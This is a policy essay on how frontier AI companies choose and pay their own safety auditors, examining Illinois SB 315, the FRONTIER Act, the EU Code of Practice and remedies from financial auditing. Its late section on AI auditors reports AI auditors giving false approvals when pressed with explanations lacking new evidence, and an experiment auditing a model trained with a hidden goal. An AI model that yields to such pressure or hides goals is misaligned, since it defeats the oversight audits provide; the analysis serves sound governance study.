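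The company, not the auditor, publishes the report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must post a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions", and describe and justify what it removed. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get a redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the bill lets the company redact that version too. An official who suspects that a company has redacted an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret would have no simple way to check.

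### When an Illinois auditor objects

The Senate's version of SB 315 has no clause on dismissing or replacing an auditor, so a company can apparently end the contract at any time without telling the state or giving a reason. By contrast, an American public company that changes its financial auditor must ask the departing firm for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's public account of the change.

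Suppose an auditor tells a developer in October that the draft report will describe a serious gap in its monitoring. The developer dismisses the auditor and hires another, who finishes a milder report in December. The developer publishes the second report on time. The 30-day deadline starts when the developer receives an audit report, so the developer has no clear duty to publish the October draft. A confidentiality agreement could also stop the first auditor from speaking, and the bill's whistleblower protections cover the developer's employees, not its auditors.

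So a developer could still try several auditors and show the public only the best result. It would have to drop the other auditors before they finished, and changing auditors late in the year would be expensive and might start rumours. A developer could avoid this by choosing a lenient auditor at the start.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest company the bill covers, and up to $3 million for each later one. Nobody else can sue under the bill. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at their second level of assurance costs $1 million or more, so a developer might save money by skipping the audit and paying the fine, though bad publicity would probably deter most companies. The bill sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless or dishonest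 report.

### The FRONTIER Act's two assessments

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further than Illinois. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four other members. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill sets different rules for two kinds of assessment.

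The first is a yearly compliance audit, which copies much of the Illinois wording. A developer hires a third party to check whether it followed its own framework. The audit applies to companies that, over three years, spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had revenue above $50 million. The auditor gets access to staff and systems as well as documents, which is a clear improvement on Illinois. The fines are much heavier, up to $1 million a day for each violation, so a developer that went without an audit for a year could owe $365 million.

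The second applies only to the biggest developers, those that have spent at least $10 billion on AI and taken in more than $5 billion over three years. They must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO judges whether the framework is good enough and assesses the company's governance, monitoring and safeguards, including for AI systems the company uses only internally. In the terms used earlier, the compliance audit is mostly an audit, and the IVO's work is closer to an appraisal.

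The IVO has to judge whether the company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. There is no accepted way to make that calculation. One honest IVO might count the diseases it expects AI to cure as a large benefit, while another might count only what the model can do today. Skreta and Veldkamp found that the gain from shopping grows with the range of opinions available, and a standard this loose would produce a very wide range.

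Licensing might make the company's freedom to choose easier to exploit. Each applicant for a licence must submit a plan of the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intends to use. The government must find every part of the plan adequate, but adequate plans could still differ a lot. If developers can see the plans, or learn about them in sales meetings, they can pick the auditor with the most convenient plan without secretly trying out any auditors first.

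The bill takes away much of the company's control over the work once it has hired an IVO:

- The IVO can ask for unredacted documents, staff and systems, and its report must describe any material limit on what it saw.
- It decides how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months.
- If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, it must file a further report within seven days.
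- If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model.

The bill requires each report to go to the government and the developer at the same time, which is probably its best defence against auditor shopping. METR did its October review of Anthropic under terms that let the company veto publication. Under this bill, the developer couldn't suppress a finished report, because an official would already have it. The developer could still object to early findings in conversation, and a worried IVO might soften them before filing. Officials can also obtain the unredacted report and its supporting material, and can ask the department to decide whether the developer removed too much from the public version.

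The bill has less detail on payment and renewal. It requires the department to write conflict-of-interest rules that make IVOs disclose their funding. It bans fees that depend on the result for the compliance audit, but the section on IVOs has no such ban, so this too would be left to the department. That section also has no rule on dismissal, so a developer could receive a critical report in March and hire another IVO for September without explaining the change. The government would know about the switch, because it would have the March report and the new IVO's name.

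### Losing a licence

Under the July bill, an IVO's licence must be revoked if the department finds that models it verified fall short of the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO would also lose its licence if its plan was misleading, its methods became obsolete or it was no longer independent of the industry.

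Losing its licence is a serious threat to an IVO, because it cannot do business without one. How well the threat deters leniency depends on how much business the IVO has to lose and how likely the government is to notice. Suppose each client is worth $5 million in future fees, and an honest bad report raises the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points. Honesty then costs the IVO an expected $2.5 million. It becomes more profitable than leniency once the chance of being caught exceeds $2.5 million divided by what the IVO would lose if caught.

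| IVO's position | What it loses if the government catches it | Chance of being caught above which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| One client, licence at risk | $5 million | 50% |
| Two clients, licence at risk | $10 million | 25% |
| Four clients, licence at risk | $20 million | 12.5% |
| Four clients, licence at risk, plus $100 million in damages | $120 million | 2.1% |

The fourth row assumes that the IVO has enough insurance to pay. The first three show that the threat of losing its licence deters an IVO most when it has most of the market. The bill would cover only a handful of developers, so if several IVOs shared them, each might have one or two clients. More competition would then leave each IVO with less to lose. Bolton and colleagues found the same effect when a second rating agency enters a market.

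The government is also unlikely to discover most mistakes by waiting for a catastrophe, so the power to order extra assessments matters a lot. The department can require one at any time, including to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, much as the re-checkers did in Gujarat. If it repeated one assessment in five and detected leniency half the time, a lenient assessment would have a 10 per cent chance of being caught. That wouldn't quite be enough in the third row, but would be ample in the fourth.

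The re-checks in Gujarat were random and certain to happen, whereas under the bill an official would have to decide to order each one. The bill also lets the department make the developer obtain the extra assessment without requiring a different IVO to do it, and a developer that asked its existing IVO to look again would learn very little.

The government may also hesitate to revoke an IVO's licence when there are few others. After Andersen collapsed in 2002, four big accounting firms remained. In 2005 federal prosecutors let one of them, KPMG, avoid trial over illegal tax shelters by paying $456 million and accepting supervision. Many observers thought the prosecutors did this partly because they feared leaving only three firms. If two IVOs divided the frontier developers between them, revoking one licence could leave half the industry without a verifier.

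The exception for IVOs that had recommended a remedy could lead an IVO to protect itself by listing every weakness it can think of, with a suggested correction for each, while still giving the developer a mild overall conclusion. The list would be useful to engineers, but outside readers would struggle to tell which weaknesses the IVO considered serious.

### Immunity from suit

The bill then removes most of the legal risk that might keep an IVO honest. If a catastrophe happens, the IVO that assessed the model is immune under federal and state law from claims for the resulting losses. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused by wilful misconduct.

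That exception is narrow. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of emergency medical products such as vaccines. Carelessness isn't enough, and the victim needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that acted in line with its duties and with government guidance can't have committed wilful misconduct. Proof that an IVO had knowingly gone easy on a client would most likely be in its emails, but the victim can't demand internal documents until the IVO has had the chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

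Suppose an IVO approves a model after skipping half of the tests in its plan, and an AI agent running on that model then destroys $2 billion of a power company's equipment without injuring anyone. The IVO could lose its licence, but the power company couldn't recover any money from it, even if the IVO had skipped the tests deliberately.

Some immunity is defensible. A catastrophe could cost far more than any IVO owns, so unlimited liability would bankrupt the IVO without compensating many victims. Fear of that liability might also keep careful organisations out of the market, including small non-profits such as METR. The immunity doesn't cover the developer, whom victims could still sue, or the firm that does the compliance audit.

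Still, this argument doesn't require full immunity for carelessness, since Congress could cap an IVO's liability at a sum it could insure against. The evidence on going-concern opinions also supports keeping some liability, because fear of lawsuits may have helped to keep those auditors honest. The July bill bans IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting anything material, but its fines apply to developers. A dishonest IVO would risk losing its licence, and perhaps prosecution under the general federal law against lying to the government.

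Simultaneous reports, broad access and extra assessments would do most to deter leniency. Mandatory revocation adds a penalty, but if IVOs have few clients, that penalty is weaker than it seems. The immunity, the vague standard and the freedom to change verifiers weaken these deterrents.

### The revised bill and its rivals

Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act late in 2026, without Obernolte's name on it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that she was still talking to him. They call the new version the least prescriptive of the three main federal bills, with no binding federal safety standards. The bill still relies on IVOs and would still let the government block dangerous models.

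The biggest change is in how the revised bill treats state law. The July bill would have barred states from imposing their own duties on frontier developers for audits, risk disclosure and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws it targeted. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill doesn't override stronger state laws. Illinois audits could therefore continue alongside the federal system, though SB 315 lets the state accept a federal audit with equivalent requirements instead. Two audits would give readers more information, but the company would choose both auditors.

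Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on IVOs, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That would increase the pressure on verifiers, because a bad report could hold up approval and delay a product worth billions of dollars, whereas under Illinois law it would just be embarrassing. An IVO would be in a similar position to a thrift's appraiser. The third bill, the SAFE AI Act, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies.

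### California, Connecticut and Europe

SB 813, a failed California bill that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have been more generous to developers. It would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer that had it would have gained a defence against lawsuits for personal injury and property damage.

The FRONTIER Act's immunity weakens the IVO's reason to be careful, while SB 813 would have given the developer a strong reason to want a lenient certifier. A certificate that can defeat a billion-dollar lawsuit is worth far more than the fee, and the developer would have chosen where to apply. Victims, who had no part in choosing the certifier, would have lost money if it was wrong.

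Connecticut is piloting IVOs. The pilot could show whether enough organisations want to do this work and how developers choose among them. It won't show whether IVOs are lenient unless someone independent repeats part of their work.

The EU has gone further in making companies explain their choices. Its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories with the most capable models agree to have independent outside evaluators test those models, and to give the evaluators adequate access, information and time.

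A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed under the Code, or if it searched for qualified evaluators early and couldn't find any. The company first judges for itself whether either exception applies, though it must justify that judgement to the EU's AI Office. Because so few evaluators are available, companies could use the second exception quite often.

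The company picks the evaluators and normally pays them, but it has to justify its choice to the AI Office based on their qualifications. Neither the Illinois bill nor the July FRONTIER bill contains this requirement. A company could write a plausible explanation for one choice, but it would be harder to keep doing so if it replaced a well-qualified evaluator after every critical report.

### The White House accord

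Under the White House accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), companies have promised to hire outside assessors sooner than any of these laws would require. The companies choose whom to hire, with no list of approved assessors or definition of independence, so they keep all four powers.

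On 3 December the companies and the chairs of the administration's AI task force agreed deadlines for four of its goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan reports that the dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January, after the deadline for hiring auditors. On this timetable, a company will choose its auditor before settling the standards the auditor is supposed to apply. It could then write those standards with that auditor's methods in mind, or let the auditor help write them.

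### Would competition make verifiers better?

Supporters of licensed verifiers think competition among them would be an advantage. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, sets out the theory. The government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private bodies to achieve it, and companies must buy oversight from one of them. These bodies compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government checks their results. Dean Ball, a policy writer, proposed a voluntary version in 2025, in which certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits over what their customers do. OpenAI has endorsed the general approach.

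The strongest reason for it is speed. Tests of AI models go out of date within months, and a federal agency can take years to write a rule. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), writing about an earlier draft of the bill, argued that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Private verifiers could also pay higher salaries than a government agency can, which matters because the same experts could work for OpenAI.

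Fathom, which promotes IVOs, praises the FRONTIER Act for not fixing a testing method. It expects competition to improve verifiers' methods, and the government to remove verifiers whose work proves inadequate. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also called the bill unusually promising.

Critics reply that IVOs would compete for developers' business. A developer may well want an IVO with good methods, since its own staff have reason to want to know if a model is dangerous. But it also wants a quick assessment, few awkward questions and a favourable report. An unusually thorough IVO has to offer something to make up for the trouble it causes. The licence sets a minimum standard, and competition could push every IVO down towards it.

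The record of similar systems supports the critics more than the supporters. American regulators officially recognized the main credit rating agencies from 1975, but the agencies still overrated mortgage bundles in the 2000s. Gujarat's auditors filed false reports despite the threat of losing their certificates. The authorities did not routinely check either group's work against an independent measurement. The July bill allows such checks, and it would probably do better if the government made them often.

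Hadfield's theory depends on the same condition. Competition improves a product when someone can tell good from bad, and for AI verification the government has to do this because neither the public nor most investors can. But an agency with enough experts to judge an IVO's assessment would have many of the experts it needed to do the assessment itself. Commenting on another plan that relies on private assessors, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that there are only about five frontier labs and suggested that the government could assess them faster and more independently than a private industry that doesn't yet exist. Private verifiers could still save the government some work, because checking a sample of their work takes less effort than doing all of it.

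The bill's sponsors seem to expect trouble too. The July text requires the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many IVOs there are and what threatens their independence. Those reports would warn Congress of problems in the market, but only after developers had been choosing their verifiers for some time.

The table shows how much of each power the company would keep.

| Rule | Selecting | Paying | Scope and access | Renewing or dismissing |
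|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Company; no audit required | Company | Company | Company |
| Illinois SB 315 (Senate version) | Company; no licence needed | Company; fee can't depend on result | Law sets the subject; company writes the framework and can restrict note-taking and copying | Company; no notice or reasons required |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 (IVOs) | Company, from licensed IVOs | Not specified; conflict rules left to the department | Mostly the IVO; government can order extra work | Company, but government has every finished report |
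| EU Code of Practice | Company; must explain its choice | Usually company | Shared; evaluators need adequate access and time | Company |
| White House accord | Company | Company | Company | Company |

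## Ways to take the choice away from the company

None of these laws and pledges stops a frontier AI company from choosing its own auditor. Financial regulators have tried several ways to limit the same choice, usually just after a scandal, and economists have measured some of the results.

### Audit committees and internal audit

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 takes the choice of auditor away from executives but leaves it inside the company. At an American listed company, a committee of directors must appoint, pay and oversee the outside auditor, who reports to the committee. Its members can't accept consulting fees from the company. A chief executive who wants a lenient auditor therefore has to persuade directors who have less to gain from leniency.

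This helps only if the directors know enough to disagree with the executives. Enron had an audit committee before the Act, and its chairman, Robert Jaedicke, was an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school. The board asked the committee to review the deals with Fastow's partnerships every year, but the committee didn't find what was wrong with them.

The Act made these committees stronger. When Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnold Wright interviewed 30 experienced auditors a few years later, the auditors thought audit committees had become more active and capable, but many said management still had a major say in hiring and dismissing auditors. That may help explain why distressed companies could still shop for opinions after 2002.

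The board committee in the White House accord also has to make sure the company fixes any problems, as Mascellino notes, but the accord doesn't specify who appoints the auditor. Stan reports that the companies only "aim" to hold a committee meeting by 31 January, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. At a company without a working committee, executives will probably choose the auditor before the directors who oversee the audit have met. A company could avoid this by having the committee sign the auditor's contract and letting only the committee end it.

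Some companies already have a suitable committee. OpenAI's board set up a safety and security committee in 2024. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, chairs it, and it has the authority to delay a release. A committee is a weaker check where one person controls the board. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so he could remove a director who insisted on a strict auditor.

Internal auditors sometimes find what outside auditors miss. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit at the phone company WorldCom, discovered that the company had hidden $3.8 billion of ordinary costs by recording them as investments. Arthur Andersen, the outside auditor, had missed this. WorldCom's finance chief, who was behind the fraud, asked Cooper to postpone her work, but she took her findings to the chairman of the audit committee.

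An AI company's internal auditors would also have full access and no confidentiality problem, but they would need a way to bypass the executives, as Cooper did. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. If the internal safety team reports to the executive who wants to release the model, a similar warning might not get past that executive.

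### Policing the auditors

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms under the SEC's supervision. It examines a selection of each firm's audits, every year for the largest firms and at least every three years for the others. It can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. Listed companies pay most of its budget through a compulsory levy, so no company can punish it by withholding a fee. Before 2002, the big firms mostly reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review around the end of 2001, as Enron was collapsing.

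The company still chooses its auditor under this system, but a lenient auditor is more likely to get caught. A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some were open to PCAOB inspection, and others were not because their governments had refused to allow it. Those open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that supervision helps even when companies keep the choice.

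Inspection hasn't made audits reliably good. In 2023 the PCAOB's inspectors found that in 46 per cent of the audits they examined, the auditor had signed the opinion without enough evidence for some part of it. Inspectors pick riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. They also need to keep their plans secret. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly because senior staff had used leaked lists of coming inspections to go back and improve the audit files.

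An auditor of AI auditors, sometimes called an "auditor of auditors", could license assessors and repeat a random sample of their work. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American brokers. Such a body could draw on the companies' expertise, but if they also controlled its budget and board, they would be choosing their assessor together.

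Some auditors want to be supervised. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a practising auditor, says that a credible audit market protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut. Such undercutting is the Gresham's dynamic that the house appraisers complained about. Desai suggests that assessors disclose their commercial relationships before they start work, and that they submit to independent quality reviews. Both writers would gain from rules that keep out cheaper competitors, but the rules could still be a good idea.

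The main danger of licensing auditors is that it makes a weak audit look authoritative. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. The best answer is to re-check audits as well as auditors' qualifications. That wouldn't take many people, because if six companies each had two audits a year, repeating one in five would add only two or three.

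### Rotation and a register of engagements

An auditor who can't be rehired has less reason to please the client. American law requires the lead partner on an audit to step down after five years, but the firm can stay indefinitely. The European Union generally requires large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, although member states can allow longer.

Italy is a good test because it required rotation decades earlier. Auditors there served three-year terms and could renew twice, so they had much more reason to please the client in the first six years than in the last three. Mara Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta found that companies' accounts were more cautious in the final term. The most likely explanation is that auditors became stricter once they had no renewal to win, though by then they also knew their clients better.

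Mandatory rotation is weak on its own. The auditors in Gujarat couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and most of their reports were still unreliable. A company that must change auditors can also use each change to look for a lenient one.

The usual objection to compulsory rotation is that new auditors know too little about the company. In a 2003 survey by Congress's audit office, nearly all the large American audit firms expected rotation to raise the cost of a first-year audit by more than 20 per cent. The PCAOB considered compulsory rotation in 2011, but the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid it, and the board dropped the idea. AI assessors would lose more from rotation than accountants do, because they often have only weeks with a model. A non-renewable term of about three years, with dismissal only for good cause, would give them time to learn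 the systems.

A register of engagements would address the problem of companies secretly trying one auditor after another. A company would have to record who it had hired and what they would examine before giving any outsider non-public access. If the work stopped early, the entry would stay on the register, and each side would give a reason. In Illinois, this would expose a developer that dismissed its auditor in October and published a milder report in December.

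Medicine has tried something similar by requiring researchers to register trials and their main outcome in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large American trials of ways to prevent or treat heart disease. Among those published before 2000, 17 out of 30 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when registration was required, only 2 out of 25 did. Other things changed too, and the later treatments may have been less promising, but selective reporting probably contributed to the earlier results.

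Companies may object that a register would tell competitors about unreleased models. The body that keeps the register could seal an entry until the model's release, or for six months, and show it to regulators in the meantime. People would also disagree about which conversations count as an engagement. A simple rule would count any access to a non-public model or internal records.

A register wouldn't expose a lenient assessor, but it would be cheap and need almost no additional experts, and the evaluators could start one without waiting for a law.

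### Assigning auditors from a common fund

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit and oversee auditing firms, collect fees from the industry, and decide which firm audits which company. Auditors would no longer depend on the company for the job or the fee, just as auditors in Gujarat did not under the new terms.

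Even a random draw among existing auditors would help, without any of them having to improve. Suppose there are four auditors. Three wrongly pass 10 per cent of unsafe companies, and the fourth wrongly passes 30 per cent. An unsafe company that chooses its own auditor will pick the fourth and get a pass 30 per cent of the time. A random draw would reduce that to 15 per cent.

Companies would want a right to refuse an auditor, for example one with close ties to a competitor. If they could refuse two of the four without giving reasons, they would reject two strict ones and get the lenient one half the time. The clearinghouse should require a documented conflict of interest for each refusal.

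The proposal's biggest weakness is that paying the fee is optional. A company that expects a bad audit can stay out unless a law or its customers require it to join. The federation has other reasons to prefer accredited private auditors, including its view that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But those decisions could also affect the clearinghouse, which would be a federal body.

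Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit run a common fund, which should ease antitrust worries about competitors pooling money. Assessors would need a track record of testing models by attacking them, as well as strong internal security. The list of approved methods could change with the technology. The AI Safety Fund, initially run by the non-profit Meridian Institute, is a precedent.

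South Korea has assigned auditors to some companies for decades. In 2009 Jeong-Bon Kim and Cheong Yi found that companies whose auditor the regulator had picked made smaller discretionary adjustments to their profits than companies that had changed auditors by choice. After an accounting scandal at Daewoo Shipbuilding, the country expanded the practice by requiring many listed companies to accept the regulator's choice of auditor for three years after choosing their own for six. Companies complained that the assigned auditors charged more, and they may have been right, but low fees were part of the problem in Gujarat.

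The United States came close to doing the same for credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a proposal from Al Franken and Roger Wicker. Under it, a new board with an investor majority would have chosen which agency gave each mortgage bundle or similar product its initial rating. The issuer could have bought more ratings but would still have had to get the assigned one.

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed that July, required the SEC to study the problem and allowed it to choose an alternative to the assignment system. SEC staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place in 2013. The SEC never adopted the system.

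Opponents had argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors would treat an assigned rating as a government endorsement. Supporters could answer the first point by noting that the board could have given more work to agencies with better records. AI assessors would be harder to judge by their records, because catastrophes are rare. A clearinghouse could instead plant known faults and count how many each assessor finds.

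The SEC had already tried a milder remedy in 2010, when it required issuers of complex products to share their data with agencies they hadn't hired. In theory, a rival agency could then expose an inflated rating. Few did, because nobody paid them to. An AI law that merely allowed second opinions could likewise produce few of them.

### Separating the lender from the appraiser

In May 2009, the Home Valuation Code of Conduct took the choice of appraiser away from the people who earned money when a loan went through. The code resulted from the New York attorney general's investigation of Washington Mutual's appraisals. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-backed companies that buy many American mortgages, agreed to stop buying loans that didn't follow it. Mortgage brokers and lenders' sales staff could no longer select or pay appraisers for loans sold to the two companies. A lender could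 use a separate department or an outside appraisal management company to do this instead.

Lei Ding and Leonard Nakamura studied approved and rejected mortgage applications and found that the code made inflated valuations less likely. Low appraisals became significantly more common, which made it harder for people to get a mortgage after the crisis. Some of those low appraisals were presumably accurate and overdue. Others may have been too low, because appraisers newly freed from pressure to inflate values might become overcautious. That also does harm when it leads lenders to wrongly reject loans.

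The code's side effects came mainly from the new intermediaries, management companies that took part of the fee that had gone to the appraiser. Appraisers told the Government Accountability Office that some of these companies paid too little and prioritised speed over quality. Estate agents also complained about appraisers who didn't know the neighbourhood. In 2010 Congress responded by requiring "customary and reasonable" fees, and new federal rules replaced the code but kept the separation between sales staff and appraisers.

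An AI company could quickly copy the separation by barring employees from choosing a model's assessor or negotiating the terms if their bonuses depend on the model's release. That would reduce the pressure from product teams, but it would do little about a chief executive who controls both those teams and the staff who choose the assessor. An outside intermediary would need a minimum fee and a minimum testing period. Otherwise it could compete for the company's business by offering quick, cheap audits, which would pass the pressure on to the assessor.

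### Insurers as paymasters

*Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay that the Institute for Law & AI republished, proposes an alternative to company-chosen verifiers. AI developers would have to buy liability insurance, and the insurers would assess the risks they were covering. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the risk would charge too little and eventually lose its own money.

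Nuclear power gives some support to this idea. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that by the 1970s American insurers expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report at the time estimated one in every 20,000. The insurers turned out to be roughly right. They had very little data, but they had money at stake and inspected the plants. Trout works for a company that insures AI risk, although he finished the research before he joined it.

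Insurers have mostly responded to AI by withdrawing. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover in total. Insurers can't see how their customers use and control AI systems, and one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once.

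Low coverage limits also weaken insurers' incentive to prevent accidents, which is the reason for involving them. Suppose thorough monitoring would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, saving society an expected $50 million a year. An insurer that covers only the first $300 million would save an expected $1.5 million a year, so it wouldn't pay for a high-assurance audit, which costs several million dollars a year. A law that requires insurance would therefore have to set a high minimum, and nobody currently sells that much cover.

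If no insurer will sell the required cover, a large developer could set up its own insurance subsidiary, which would hardly be an independent check. Trout prefers a mutual, a non-profit insurer that the AI companies would own jointly. Each company would have a reason to watch the others, because all of them would pay for any one company's accident. If that failed, the government could make insurers offer cover through a shared pool. Both arrangements exist in nuclear power, but a mutual of six AI companies would spread the risk across very few members.

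Insurers also care about what they have to pay, which may differ from the harm done. Trout describes cyber insurers whose lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing findings with the insured company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. An insurer of AI companies might similarly prefer an assessor who writes little down. Laws that require companies to report incidents, and liability that doesn't depend on proving negligence, would make this harder.

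CSIS also wants governments to license independent verifiers, because insurers would still need someone to tell them what is happening inside their customers' systems. If the insurer chose and paid the verifier, though, the verifier's client would at least want to hear bad news. CSIS notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, so insurers probably can't do this job for frontier AI soon.

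### Government evaluators

A government evaluator doesn't depend on the company's fee, and under a compulsory system the company can't dismiss it. The draft SAFE AI Act takes this approach, and the MONITOR Act does so in part by giving the government the final say on releases. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors on site at power plants since the late 1970s. It moves each inspector after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff they inspect.

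A company that can't choose its assessor still has reason to lobby the people who do, and it may get a different one. During the thrift crisis, Lincoln Savings couldn't choose its federal examiners, and those in San Francisco wanted to act against it. Keating had raised about $1.3 million for the campaigns and causes of five senators, who met regulators on his behalf in 1987. The next year, federal officials in Washington took Lincoln away from the San Francisco office and started a new examination.

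Governments also have their own interest in the result. The executive branch buys AI, controls export licences for chips, and can bring antitrust cases against the companies, as Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman point out. They worry most about an official who wants a model with a secret loyalty to the administration, since the only government bodies able to detect that loyalty would also answer to the administration. A more ordinary problem is that a military that relies on a model may not want to hear that the model is unsafe. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier labs worth up to $200 million each.

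Recent events support this objection. The US government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. But according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing research.

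Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether political pressure has affected a test. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the White House's framework for testing models kept its criteria and its "trusted partners" from the public. Keeping some test questions secret makes sense, since companies could train on them, but there are few good reasons to hide who the evaluators are.

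Dillingham and his co-authors propose an evaluator under Congress, with legal authority to test the models that government uses and a duty to report publicly where possible. This would provide an alternative to the executive branch's evaluators, which answer to the president. Politics could still influence its work, because the same party may control both Congress and the White House. A government evaluator would be more credible if it had a fixed budget and a director whom the president couldn't easily dismiss, but the Supreme Court decisions that worry the Federation of American Scientists may make it hard to protect the director.

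### AI auditors

AI systems could ease the shortage of qualified people. An AI system could read every incident log instead of a sample, and finish in hours. It could also run on the company's own computers, so no outsider would need to take confidential files away.

A company might be able to persuade an AI auditor to change its judgement. In a 2026 test of AI auditors on 150 cases, explanations that offered no new evidence led to false approval 12 per cent of the time. A reminder to stay independent reduced this to 4 per cent. Human auditors have had professional rules about independence for decades, though, and those rules have rarely been enough.

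A company could also easily repeat the attempt. If each new explanation had an independent 12 per cent chance of winning a false approval, five would give the company a 47 per cent chance of getting at least one. If each had a 4 per cent chance, the figure would still be 18 per cent. Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, since an AI auditor that rejects one excuse may reject similar ones, but the company could learn from each refusal and improve its story.

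The obvious precaution is to have someone outside the company run the AI auditor, keep a record of every session, and require new evidence before the auditor changes a finding. The choice of model also matters. A developer that audits itself with its own model may get an auditor with the same blind spots, and an outsider who rents a competitor's model indirectly involves that competitor in the audit.

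An auditor's access to the model may matter more than whether the auditor is human. Dillingham and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked several teams of auditors to find it. The teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only ask it questions failed. An AI auditor that could only ask questions would probably have had trouble too, however many it asked.

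### Comparing the remedies when experts are scarce

These remedies compete for the same few hundred specialists. If a new regulator hired 60 people from a pool of 300, it would take a fifth of the specialists, including some from the non-profits that do the work now. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Remedy | Independence from the company | Expertise | Confidentiality | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
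| Board committee and internal audit | Low to moderate | High inside the company; directors vary | Very good | Can start now |
| Oversight body for auditors | Moderate; company still chooses | Needs a small expert staff | Good | Years to build |
| Rotation | Moderate | Lost at each change | More outsiders learn secrets | Slower after each change |
| Register of engagements | Low to moderate; exposes retries | Needs almost none | Good if entries stay sealed at first | Months to set up |
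| Assignment from a common fund | High | Same people as now | Company must admit assessors it didn't choose | A year or more |
| Insurers | High if enough of their money is at stake | Low so far | Good | Probably many years |
| Government evaluators | High, but exposed to politics | Hard to recruit at government pay | Good, sometimes excessive | SAFE AI Act: most measures after 18 months |
| AI auditors | Depends on who runs them | Broad but little tested | Very good if run on site | Very fast |

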